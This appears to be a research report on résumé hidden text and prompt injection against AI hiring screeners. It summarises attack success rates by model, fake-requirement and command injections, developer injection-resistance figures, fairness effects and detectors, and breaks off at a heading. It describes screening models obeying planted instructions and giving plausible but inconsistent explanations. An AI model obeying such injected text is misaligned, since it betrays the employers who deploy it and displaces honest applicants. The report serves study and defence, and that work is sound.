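Hidden text often changes a model's verdict in laboratory tests. The effect ranges from almost nothing to near certainty, depending on the model, how much it reasons before answering, and what the added text contains. Most of the numbers come from two studies. One measured whether the text raised a candidate's label, and the other measured whether it moved a resume up a ranking. Both used models that are no longer the newest, and developers report that current models resist planted commands far better. But most applicants who hide text do not hide commands, so those reports cover only part of the problem.

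### Raising a label

For *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings from 14 fields. They used an embedding model to pair each profile with the jobs it most resembled, then drew 150 pairs at random. Each language model labelled the candidate in each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers then added manipulative text to the profile and asked the model again. They counted the manipulation as successful if the label rose at all, even from no match to potential match.

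The researchers tried four types of manipulation. In the first, they told the model directly that the candidate was a strong match. In the second, they listed keywords from the job posting, and in the third, they added an invented job that supplied the required experience. In the fourth, they falsely claimed that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The keywords and invented experience were mainly data injection. The false requirements mixed data with instructions, because they included requests for a high label.

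The study tested nine models, three of them at two settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence, as a percentage.

| Model and setting | Direct instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3 | 32.8 | 14.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5 | 46.2 | 22.5 | 81.2 |
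| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B distilled version) | 29.9 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 16.2 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 11.9 | 28.7 | 7.3 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 28.9 | 13.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6 | 40.0 | 6.6 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
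| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 92.3 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.6 | 99.6 | 82.4 | 99.5 |

The most important result is that manipulation changed GPT-5 Mini's verdict about 95% of the time at minimal reasoning effort and about 21% at high effort, averaged over the four types. An employer who knew only the model's name could not tell which rate applied. More reasoning also made Qwen3 more resistant to every type of manipulation. It made GPT-OSS more resistant to three of the four, but the fourth, invented experience, worked more often at high effort than at low.

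Keywords were the weakest type of hidden text on nearly every model. Excluding the two GPT-5 rows at minimal effort, they succeeded between 7% and 23% of the time, compared with 33% to 98% for false requirements. The four types also differed in length and repetition, so the study cannot show how much of the difference in success came from their content. Zhang and colleagues found that real applicants most often hide lists of skills, a form of keyword text.

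The GPT-5 results at minimal effort are odd because even keywords succeeded more than 80% of the time. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may be responsible, because it teaches a model to judge whether its own output would be harmful, and a favourable label looks harmless. But GPT-5 Mini had the same training at both settings, so training alone cannot explain the gap between 95% and 21%. Alternatively, the models may have given the original profiles unusually low labels at minimal effort, which almost any addition would have raised. The study did not include a control with harmless text of the same length, which would have tested this.

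Chance may also account for some of the successes. The models ran at their default settings, at which the same prompt can produce different answers, and a label that rose by chance would count as a success. The account of the experiment mentions no repeated runs and gives no margins of error. Each model's lowest success rate is a rough upper limit on the effect of chance, provided the added text did not lower many labels. For GPT-4o Mini this limit is about 7%, so chance cannot explain the 97.5% success rate for false requirements, but it could explain most of the apparent effect of keywords.

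The number of candidates behind each rate is also unclear. The paper describes a sample of 150 pairs but compares three of the models on 463 pairs. Every rate for Qwen3 8B without reasoning is a multiple of 1.25 percentage points after rounding, as it would be if the model had been tested on 20 candidates with four versions of each manipulation. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

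### Candidates who could not rise

Mu and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the total number of candidates, including those who already had the top label and could not rise. This makes manipulation look weaker on models that give many candidates the top label even without it.

The paper reports the original labels for three models. DeepSeek gave 34.1% of candidates the top label, strong match, so its success rate could not exceed about 66%. Its 52.9% success rate for false requirements is therefore about 80% of the candidates whose labels could rise. Gemini gave only 1.3% the top label, so its similar success rate of 50.8% is about half of those who could rise. Qwen3 without reasoning gave 19.0% the top label, so with a success rate of 81.2%, nearly all the remaining candidates moved up. These shares are approximate because the original labels come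 from the larger set of 463 pairs.

The same labels show how much the outcome depends on the model even without manipulation. DeepSeek labeled 80.3% of the candidates strong or potential matches, and Gemini labeled 19.9%. An employer's switch from Gemini to DeepSeek would help most candidates more than a hidden list of keywords would.

A higher label is less worrying if the candidate was a borderline case. To check for this, the researchers asked three people with experience of hiring in software and machine learning to label 61 pairs. All three agreed on only 20 pairs, and in 19 of those they judged the candidate unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these 19 candidates when there was no manipulation, but manipulation raised the label 42.2% of the time, averaged over models and types of manipulation. The group is very small, but the result suggests that added text can promote candidates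 whom experienced people would agree to reject.

### Moving up a ranking

Recruiters often work from a ranked list, where a candidate's position matters more than a label. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic resumes for an IT support specialist job, given the job posting. The resumes followed one template. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job, and in the other, five had five years and five had ten.

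The researchers added a sentence to one resume at a time and compared the resume's rank before and after the change. One version praised the candidate, and the other told the model to prefer the candidate. Neither gave the candidate a new qualification. The models received plain text, so the test did not distinguish hidden sentences from visible ones. The researchers ran each set-up for 100 rounds with the resumes in random order. Randomizing the order was sensible because Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that models comparing two resumes picked the stronger one much more often when it came second.

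The table shows the average number of places gained and, after it, the share of trials in which the resume rose at all.

| Manipulated resume | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, equal pool | Praise | 4.2 places, 86% | 0.6 places, 7% |
| Any, equal pool | Command | 4.1 places, 85% | 2.4 places, 60% |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 places, 59% | 0.1 places, 14% |
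| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | Command | 2.0 places, 79% | 1.0 places, 49% |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 places, 41% | 0.0 places, 7% |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | Command | 6.5 places, 93% | 2.6 places, 46% |

A gain of four places is close to the maximum possible, because a resume already in first place cannot rise and one in second can rise only one place. If the added sentence had moved every resume in the equal pool to first place, the average gain would have been 4.5 places and the success rate 90%. DeepSeek came near both limits with either sentence.

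The mixed pool needs the same adjustment. Suppose the five more experienced candidates would normally fill the top five places. Moving each of them to first place would then give an average gain of two places and a success rate of 80%. For the other five, the average gain would be seven places and the success rate 100%. DeepSeek's results with the command are close to these maximums for both groups, because it put nearly any resume with the command at or near the top, whether the candidate had ten years of experience or five.

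Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for the command on GPT-4o-mini and for praise on DeepSeek, where the average gain over the whole pool fell from 4.2 places to about 2.2. It doesn't hold for the command on DeepSeek, where the average gain was 4.1 places in the equal pool and 4.2 in the mixed one.

Praise had much less effect on GPT-4o-mini, though two of the figures are hard to reconcile. In the equal pool, praise raised resumes by an average of 0.638 places, even though only 7.4% of them rose. For both figures to be right, almost every resume that rose would have had to jump from last place to first. One of the figures is probably wrong, but the effect is small by either measure.

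Average gain guards against chance better than the success rate in the label study, because random rises and falls cancel out. But the experiment used only one job, one template and one measure of quality, and every candidate met the minimum requirement. It shows that a command can put a less experienced candidate ahead of a more experienced one, but not that it can get an unqualified candidate shortlisted. These results are also for a lone manipulator, and the advantage shrinks as more applicants try the same thing.

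Both studies tested GPT-4o Mini. In the first, a direct instruction raised its label for 13% of candidates, while in the second, a command improved its ranking of equal candidates 60% of the time. The studies used different wording and resumes, but asking for a label rather than a ranking probably mattered too. A label changes only if the text moves a candidate past a threshold, whereas even a slight preference is enough to reorder ten almost identical resumes. Real applicant pools are more varied, but a popular opening may attract dozens of applicants with very similar records.

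### Newer open models and their explanations

Roy and colleagues tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. All four are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They had GPT-5.6 write resumes for 14 jobs in India and told the screening model to shortlist only candidates who met every mandatory requirement. They planted three kinds of instruction in the resumes. One demanded a particular result, another falsely claimed that someone with authority had approved an exception, and the third was meant to make the model accept weaker evidence.

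Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied with the hidden instructions. The paper's rate of about 96% can apply only to the more compliant models, since the fourth obeyed much less often. A warning and similar measures greatly reduced compliance in some models, but one kept complying under a defence that worked on others. A 2026 release date was not enough to make a model safe to use as a screener.

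A manipulated model can give a recruiter plausible reasons for its choice, as Wirth (2026) showed in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, a qualitative study of one model family. Roy and colleagues compared models' explanations with the resumes and the screening rules, covering both planted text and improper requests from people using the software. The explanation contained a new inconsistency in all 93 cases where the manipulation reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. A recruiter who reads only the summary may therefore miss a bad verdict, but has a chance of catching it by checking the stated reasons against the resume.

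### What developers report about current models

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with most major models. In 2026 these cards showed large improvements in resistance to indirect prompt injection, where instructions are planted in third-party material such as a web page or document.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI generated the attacks with the same kind of automated system it used in training, so the result may overstate the model's resistance. The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

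Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose system card came out in July 2026, also did well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

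Resistance to injections has not improved steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this inconspicuously below a reassuring headline. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Google has disclosed less, and according to VentureBeat, its card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute injection rates.

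*INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark, tested models from several developers on 40 tasks. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of the runs without defenses. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A small model may resist partly because it is less able to do what an attacker wants.

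### How far these tests apply to resumes

The tests are most relevant to hidden commands, because ignoring an instruction in a resume takes much the same ability as ignoring one on a web page. Most applicants are less skilled than the attackers in these tests, and they rarely get 15 attempts at the same opening or see how the software responded. A plain request for a high rating would probably fail against the best current models much more often than it did against the models in the label study.

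The tests measure whether a model follows an instruction, so they provide little evidence about data injection. Over 90% of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contained no instructions. A model that resists commands can still count planted skills. In the label study, invented experience succeeded more often than direct instructions in 10 of the 12 model settings.

The developers' tests also measure a different kind of failure. Gray Swan's attacks were designed to make an AI agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. Each of these is plainly harmful and either happens or does not. A screener that rates a candidate a little too highly has taken no forbidden action. Developers may have trained a model thoroughly against harmful actions without doing much about inflated ratings.

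An employer may not get the protection described in the system card, either. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, and VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.8 card, reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent at a rate of 31% before its safeguards engaged. A hiring vendor that sends resumes to a model through its own software may not have the same safeguards. It may also use an older or smaller model, or a low reasoning setting, to save money on thousands of applications. The GPT-5 Mini results show how much a setting can matter. Greenhouse names OpenAI as its provider, but applicants and employers can't tell from that alone which model and settings are in use.

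### From the laboratory to a hiring product

A laboratory success rate applies to the particular model, prompt and set of resumes tested. In all these studies, the researchers controlled what text reached the model. In the label study, that text included formatting code that PDF extraction would normally leave out. An actual tracking system parses the file first and may lose some of the text. Roy and colleagues did not study extraction, recruiters' behaviour or the final hiring decision.

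The product's design matters as much as the model. A hidden command is more likely to change the result in a system like Employ's, where the model gives the overall judgement, than in one like PageUp's, where ordinary code computes the score.

The measured effect of hidden text can depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a resume for a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they instead added three preferred qualifications, the score rose to 81.2. But the model shortlisted every version when it had to answer yes or no. Hidden text could likewise change a score without changing the shortlist, so it might appear to work in a product that sorts applicants by score but not in one that only recommends or rejects them.

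Laboratory success rates could be too high or too low for a given employer, because recruiters still choose which resumes to read. A rise from no match to potential match counts as a success in the laboratory, but it may leave the applicant below everyone the recruiter has time to consider. The recruiter may also find the hidden text. However, a small rise in a crowded ranking can be enough to get a resume opened. There is no standard way to adjust laboratory rates for these effects.

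Testing a real product would do more to answer this question than another comparison of models, but no published test of a commercial hiring product has surfaced. The closest may be a 2025 study by Akdemir and Levy. According to Mu and colleagues, it used real-world manipulations against a model that scored resumes on individual job requirements.

Vendors could run such a test without affecting any applicant by putting invented resumes, with and without the added text, through a separate copy of their product. They would need to repeat each run to measure how much results vary by chance, and include harmless added text as a control. Roy and colleagues advise reassessing a screening system whenever its model, prompt or screening rules change, because any of these changes can alter how it behaves.

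## Who gains and who loses when applicants manipulate the screener?

An applicant who gets an interview by manipulating the screener takes it from someone else, because the employer can offer only a limited number of interviews. At current rates of manipulation, the average honest applicant loses little. The loss is greater where interviews are scarce, and it falls mainly on applicants near the cut-off.

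### When many applicants do it

Besides testing a single manipulated resume, Baxi and colleagues added their sentence of praise or command to several of the ten resumes at once, trying every possible combination (252 when five resumes had the sentence) in each of 30 rounds. In the pool of equally experienced candidates, the advantage on DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank steadily as more resumes contained the sentence. Once about 80% of them did, almost none rose in the ranking. The command lost its effect on GPT-4o-mini in the same way, while praise had little effect on that model however many resumes contained it.

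The main reason is that the number of places is fixed. Ten resumes fill ranks one to ten whatever the model does, so one resume can move up only if another moves down. If the sentence always lifted a resume above every resume without it, the average changes in rank would be as follows.

| Manipulated resumes out of ten | Places gained by each manipulated resume | Places lost by each honest resume |
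|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

As more applicants manipulate the screener, manipulators gain less and the remaining honest applicants lose more. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on honest rivals, but it can be inferred from their results for a single manipulator. When one resume gained 4.2 places on DeepSeek, the other nine must have lost an average of almost half a place each.

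The fixed number of places does not fully explain the result when 80% of resumes are manipulated. If the sentence still worked perfectly and the model otherwise kept the same order, about two thirds of the eight manipulated resumes would move ahead of at least one of the two honest ones. The actual success rate was near zero, which suggests that the model also gave the sentence less weight when most resumes contained it.

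In the mixed pool, the researchers let either only the more experienced candidates or only the less experienced ones manipulate the screener. The gains again shrank as more of the group did so. The command helped most when only a few of the less experienced candidates used it.

Far fewer than 80% of real applicants manipulate the screener. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of resumes, so most manipulators compete mainly with honest applicants, which is when manipulation helps them most. But manipulators could begin to crowd each other out well before they reach 80% of the pool, because applicants care about getting an interview. If a job has 250 applicants and five interviews, successful manipulators start to compete with each other for interviews once they exceed 2% of the pool.

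### Who loses the interviews

Suppose 10,000 people compete for 500 interviews, so each has a 5% chance. If 1% of them manipulate the screener and all 100 get interviews, the other 9,900 share the remaining 400, and their chance falls to 4.04%. Without manipulation they would have had 495 interviews, so 95 honest people miss out.

This is an upper bound for these numbers because it assumes manipulation always works. In Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto points out that a recruiter still reads the resume and can turn down a candidate the AI recommended. Suppose manipulation secures an interview for only some of the 100, and the rest compete on the same terms as everyone else. The honest applicants' chance of an interview is then 4.52% if half succeed, 4.81% if a fifth do, and 4.90% if a tenth do. The loss shrinks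 almost in proportion to the success rate.

Hidden commands are even rarer, appearing in about one resume in 1,400, or seven of these 10,000. Even if all seven worked, the other applicants would each have a 4.93% chance.

Manipulation harms honest applicants more when interviews are harder to get. If 250 people applied for five interviews and 1% of them manipulated the screener successfully, the manipulators would take half the interviews on average, and an honest applicant's chance of getting one would fall from 2% to about 1%.

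These averages also don't show which applicants lose out. If the software otherwise ranks people sensibly, the strongest candidates keep their interviews and those just above the cut-off lose theirs. In SocialTalent's *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, Nathalia Aryani, an HR director at a property management company, says recruiters often work in batches and stop once they have enough qualified candidates. They may therefore never read the application of someone pushed into a later batch. Aryani also says recruiters rely on interviews and other checks, which should stop many unqualified manipulators from being hired. But by then the displaced applicant has already lost an interview, and the employer has wasted it on someone unqualified.

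### When manipulation costs some people more

So far the example has treated all honest applicants alike. Strategic classification is the theory of how people change their features to suit a decision rule, and how the decision-maker should respond. In the usual model, an employer who wants to judge applicants on their original features announces a rule, and applicants then alter those features if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. Earlier work by Hardt and colleagues showed that when the effort and expense are the same for everyone, an employer who knows them can sometimes allow for the manipulation and recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

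*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines what happens when manipulation is harder for one group than for another. To illustrate the result with an invented example, suppose applicants with a true score of at least 60 are qualified. Members of an advantaged group would find it worthwhile to add up to 20 points, and members of a disadvantaged group at most 10.

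If everyone belonged to the advantaged group, the employer could set the bar at 80, which only people with true scores of 60 or more could reach. For the disadvantaged group alone, the right bar would be 70. But the employer has to use one bar for both groups. If it chooses 75, it accepts advantaged applicants with true scores of 55 to 60, who are unqualified, and rejects disadvantaged applicants with true scores of 60 to 65, who are qualified. Moving the bar between 70 and 80 changes how many mistakes of each kind the employer makes, but not which group benefits. A bar outside that range is worse for the employer.

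Hu and colleagues proved this for any single score, and for several features at once if costs rise linearly. It can happen even when the employer is unbiased, as long as the employer cannot use a separate rule for each group.

Helping the disadvantaged group to manipulate can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, the employer pays 44% of that group's costs, then raises the passing score from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. It now rejects some qualified members of the group whom it previously accepted, and those who still pass spend more than before despite the subsidy. The employer gains, but no applicant in either group is better off. The researchers also found cases in which the employer and both groups would prefer that nobody could manipulate. These proofs show that such outcomes are possible, not how common they are.

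Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) showed in *Strategic Ranking* that when applicants compete for a fixed number of places and effort is equally burdensome for everyone, their chances end up the same as before anyone made an effort. If a score is worth reaching for one applicant, a more skilled applicant will find it worthwhile to reach at least that score, so the ranking stays the same and the applicants gain nothing from their effort. If one group has fewer resources, competition can widen the gap between groups. The researchers also found that choosing partly at random reduces the pressure on applicants but gives the institution a weaker intake.

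In Fortune's *Robots screening robots* (2026), the career coach Jeremy Schifeling describes the wider use of AI by applicants and employers as an arms race "that no one wins". Hidden text is even more wasteful than the effort in the ranking model, where the institution at least benefits from higher scores, because hiding a sentence in a resume doesn't make anyone a better employee.

The theory fits hidden keywords better than hidden commands. It assumes that a bigger improvement takes more effort, which is roughly true of someone adding evidence to reach a higher score. A command takes about the same effort for strong and weak applicants, and on DeepSeek it put less experienced candidates near the top, which a higher passing score would not prevent.

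It is also unclear which groups find hidden text harder or riskier to use. Adding the text is easy, so the obstacles are mostly learning about the trick and risking discovery. Baxi and colleagues worry that people who already face barriers may have less access to coaching. But anyone can ask a chatbot for help, and that may be easier than paying a professional resume writer. The hireEZ data showed only small differences between the groups it covered, so the theory gives a reason to look for unequal effects but does not establish that hidden text has them.

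### What stricter screening costs honest applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how the employer's response affects applicants. It defines the social burden of a rule as the average minimum cost to a qualified person of being accepted. In the example above, a qualified applicant with a true score of 70 doesn't need to do anything when the bar is 60. If the employer raises the bar to 80 to keep out manipulators, she must inflate her score by ten points or be rejected.

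If the employer keeps the bar it would use for honest applicants, some manipulators get through. Milli and colleagues proved that any other bar that makes the employer more accurate also increases the social burden. The most accurate bar is therefore not necessarily the best one, and they suggest that institutions consider a bar between the two.

A stricter rule also widens the gap in burden between groups. If two groups are equally qualified but each improvement takes one of them twice as much effort, that group's burden is always twice as large, so the difference grows as the rule gets stricter. The gap can widen even when improving takes both groups the same effort, if qualified members of one group tend to look worse on paper. The paper gives the example of grammatical errors in a job application. They may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant may make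 them because English is her second language.

The researchers illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the lending threshold placed a larger extra burden on creditworthy Black borrowers. Because the researchers assumed a cost for each additional point, the data support the direction of the effect more than its size. They also don't show whether a similar gap in hiring would be unlawful discrimination.

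Dartmouth recommends relying less on resume text and more on structured questions and verified skills. Employers can respond to hidden text this way without raising a score threshold. It would make a planted list of skills less useful and may well improve selection, but honest applicants would have to answer the questions too. Someone who applies for 50 jobs may have to answer them 50 times because of a trick few other applicants use.

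### Deception or self-defence?

Critics of hidden text mainly object that it deceives the recruiter and is unfair to other applicants. According to The Star, the graduate who got six interviews after adding hidden prompts spoke anonymously because her employer did not know what she had done. She would have had much less reason to keep it secret if she had only reworded her resume.

Some people in recruitment are more sympathetic to the applicants. MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) introduces a column by the recruiter Deepali Vyas, who does not blame the candidates and argues that hiring systems reward people who know how to talk to machines over people who can do the job. SocialTalent likewise argues that employers should blame the opacity of their systems before they blame an applicant for testing them.

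Stephen Harris, a job seeker quoted by Jewish World Review, says he will stop using AI to write his resume when recruiters stop using it to evaluate him. This is a reasonable defence of AI-written resumes, because the recruiter can read everything the AI wrote, but it does not justify hiding part of the resume from her.

A stronger argument is that applicants who manipulate the software are defending themselves against a careless system they never agreed to. Most employers surveyed for *Hidden Workers* believed that their process screened out qualified people, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down.

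But self-defence normally justifies harming the person responsible for the threat, not a bystander. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the employer still holds 500 interviews. Most of the harm falls on the 95 honest applicants who lose theirs, and they faced the same opaque software. The applicant also cannot tell whether the software would have treated her unfairly. She has the milder option of tailoring her visible resume, which should work better now than it did with older software because language models depend less on exact keywords.

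Even if the screener chose at random, every applicant would have the same 5% chance of an interview, and a manipulator who guaranteed herself one would take far more than that share. Her rivals would therefore have a complaint even though, as a defender could argue, they have no right to places that a bad system awarded them. This unfairness to rivals seems the stronger of the two objections. Complaints about opacity do not answer it, though they are good reasons for employers to explain their screening and correct its mistakes.

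If manipulation became common, each honest applicant would lose more by abstaining and so face more pressure to join in. Joining in would then be easier to excuse, but the practice would be no more useful, because applicants would mostly cancel out each other's gains.

### The applicant who hides only true qualifications

If an applicant hides a list of skills in her application and has all of them, this is less deceptive than inventing them, though the recruiter may still be wrong about why the software rated her highly.

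Whether the list is unfair to rivals depends on what the software would have done without it. If a parsing error would have made the software miss her degree, the list might only restore the rank she deserved, and the person she displaced would otherwise have benefited from the error. If the software would have read her resume correctly, the list may earn her credit for minor skills that equally qualified rivals left out to keep their resumes short. She usually can't tell which is the case.

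The self-defence argument is most persuasive for this applicant, because she wants the software to judge her on the facts. But she could print the same list in visible text and the software would normally extract the same words, so hiding it only keeps it from the recruiter. The concealment is hard to justify, even though the harm is probably small.

A qualified applicant who hides a command has a much weaker case. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, the command moved qualified people above others with twice their experience. Being qualified does not entitle an applicant to skip comparison with other qualified applicants.

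### Could employers plant hidden text too?

Employers have their own reasons to distrust applications. When the news organisation The Markup (2026) was hiring, it received nearly identical four-sentence answers about why people wanted the job, which summarised its "About" page and the job posting. Some resumes described work that did not fit the stated employer but almost perfectly matched the posting.

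An employer could try to catch such applicants by hiding an instruction in the posting that would leave a recognisable mark on an AI-written answer. There is little reliable evidence of how many employers do this or how well it works. It would also be a deception, though one aimed at the applicant rather than her rivals. It could also catch the wrong people, such as an applicant who used a chatbot only to tidy up her own answer, or a blind applicant whose screen-reading software read the hidden instruction aloud as part of the posting.

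## Can hidden text be detected or made harmless, and who is wrongly flagged?

Software can find hidden text in resumes cheaply and fairly accurately by comparing the text in a file with the text visible on the page. The best-tested inexpensive detector wrongly flags fewer than one honest resume in 500. It may also flag people who did not know their file contained hidden text, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Employers can avoid most of the harm to both groups by removing hidden text before the model reads a resume, instead of rejecting the applicant. Defences that rely on the model to resist manipulation are less dependable, and in one study they made a screener turn down many honest candidates.

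### Two detectors built for resumes

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for PDF resumes. The cheaper one, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, works in two stages. First, ordinary code measures how each piece of text would look on the page, including its size and contrast with the background, and picks out passages that a person could hardly see. This stage clears about 98% of resumes without using a language model. Then a language model (GPT-5 in the study) reads only the suspicious passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident. The software flags the resume if the model classifies any passage as manipulation.

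The other detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, has a model compare images of the pages with the extracted text and judge whether any mismatch is deliberate. It does not depend on a fixed set of measurements, but the model has to process every page of every resume. It took an average of 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134 per resume (about $13,400 per million), compared with 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 (about $100 per million) for the cascade detector.

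Zhang and colleagues compared the two detectors on the 62,029 of 83,277 Applicant Match resumes that both had processed successfully. They then checked some of the results by hand, counting a flag as correct if the passage was where the detector had reported it, was invisible or barely visible to a person, and appeared to be a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening software.

| Which detector flagged the resume | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
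|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks give an estimate of each detector's precision, the share of its flagged resumes that were manipulated. The cascade detector flagged 793 resumes. If all 517 in the first row and 60% of the 276 in the second were manipulated, about 683 of its flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%. The comparison detector flagged 602 resumes, about 558 of them correctly, a precision of 92.7%.

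Recall, the share of manipulated resumes that a detector flags, is harder to estimate because nobody has read all 61,151 cleared resumes. Together, the two detectors caught an estimated 724 manipulated resumes. The cascade detector found about 94% of these and the comparison detector about 77%. Both figures are upper limits on recall because they leave out any manipulated resumes that both detectors missed.

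An employer could run the cheap detector on every resume and the expensive one only on those it flags. In this sample, the 793 extra checks would have cost about $11 in total. They would have removed nearly all of the wrong flags, but also about 166 correct ones. That loss is worth accepting if a flag has serious consequences for the applicant, but not if the software simply deletes the hidden passage.

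### Why general-purpose detectors did badly

Security researchers had already built detectors for prompt injection in any kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text.

| Detector | Manipulated resumes caught, out of 100 | Honest resumes flagged, out of 9,900 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% | 7.0% |
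| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% | 5.0% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | more than 9,000 | 0.9% | 87.0% |

DataSentinel caught most of the manipulated resumes only because it flagged nearly everything. The other two flagged very few resumes of any kind.

PromptArmor had done far better in its developers' tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low error rates on a benchmark for AI agents, even when software generated new attacks using feedback from earlier ones. The results on resumes were worse because PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, and more than 90% of the hidden text in the hireEZ resumes contained none. Once extracted, a hidden list of skills looks just like a printed one. The few commands were also short passages in long documents.

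Extracting the text also discards the best evidence of manipulation. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested this with 29,322 computer-generated PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, again had low recall. A detector that also used the file's structure correctly classified 95.9% of a test set with equal numbers of manipulated and harmless files. Detectors that used only structure did poorly when each manipulated file had a closely matched harmless one. The researchers do not claim that their detector would work as well on real documents. Their files were one-page handouts, memos, forms and similar documents, all from the same generator.

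The comparison by Zhang and colleagues favours their own two detectors, because both had already flagged all 100 of the manipulated resumes it used, so it cannot show how large their advantage is. But two of the researchers, Neil Gong and Dawn Song, had helped to develop PromptArmor and DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make those tools look bad.

### How many flags are wrong

The cascade detector flagged 793 of 62,029 resumes, and an estimated 110 of those flags were wrong. At the same rate, a million applications would produce roughly 12,800 flags, about 1,780 of them wrong. This estimate depends on a sample of 100 resumes that the researchers checked from those that only this detector flagged. Allowing for chance in that sample, the number of wrong flags per million could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 2,200. The comparison detector would produce about 710 wrong flags per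 million.

A detector's precision also depends on how common manipulation is. If half as many applicants hid text, the cascade detector would still wrongly flag about 1,780 resumes per million but would correctly flag only about 5,500, so its precision would fall from 86% to 76%. A vendor that quotes a precision figure should therefore also give the share of manipulated resumes in the test.

Accuracy on a balanced test can mislead when few resumes contain hidden text. Suppose the detector in *CrackedPDFs*, which was 95.9% accurate, made errors equally often on manipulated and harmless files. If 1% of a million resumes contained hidden text, it would correctly flag about 9,600 resumes and wrongly flag about 40,600 honest ones, so about four in five flags would be mistakes. It might do better on real resumes, because the researchers deliberately made the harmless files in the test resemble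 the manipulated ones.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports a lower false-alarm rate for a detector that first looks for text resembling a command, then makes an image of that part of the page and uses character-recognition software to check whether the words are visible. The detector raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine learning conference, or about 920 per million. This rate is not directly comparable with the cascade detector's, because PhantomLint checks only passages that resemble commands and the test used academic papers. The detector also found the hidden commands in all 113 real documents that contained them, 65 of which were CVs. However, Murray had found most of these documents by searching the web for familiar phrases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how many hidden commands it would catch in ordinary applications. It took an average of about 44 seconds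 per document on the real examples.

The average rate also doesn't show how unevenly wrong flags are distributed. Features of the file cause most of them, so an applicant who sends the same resume to 50 employers that use the same detector may be wrongly flagged 50 times and is unlikely to find out why, while most honest applicants are never flagged.

### Innocent reasons for hidden text

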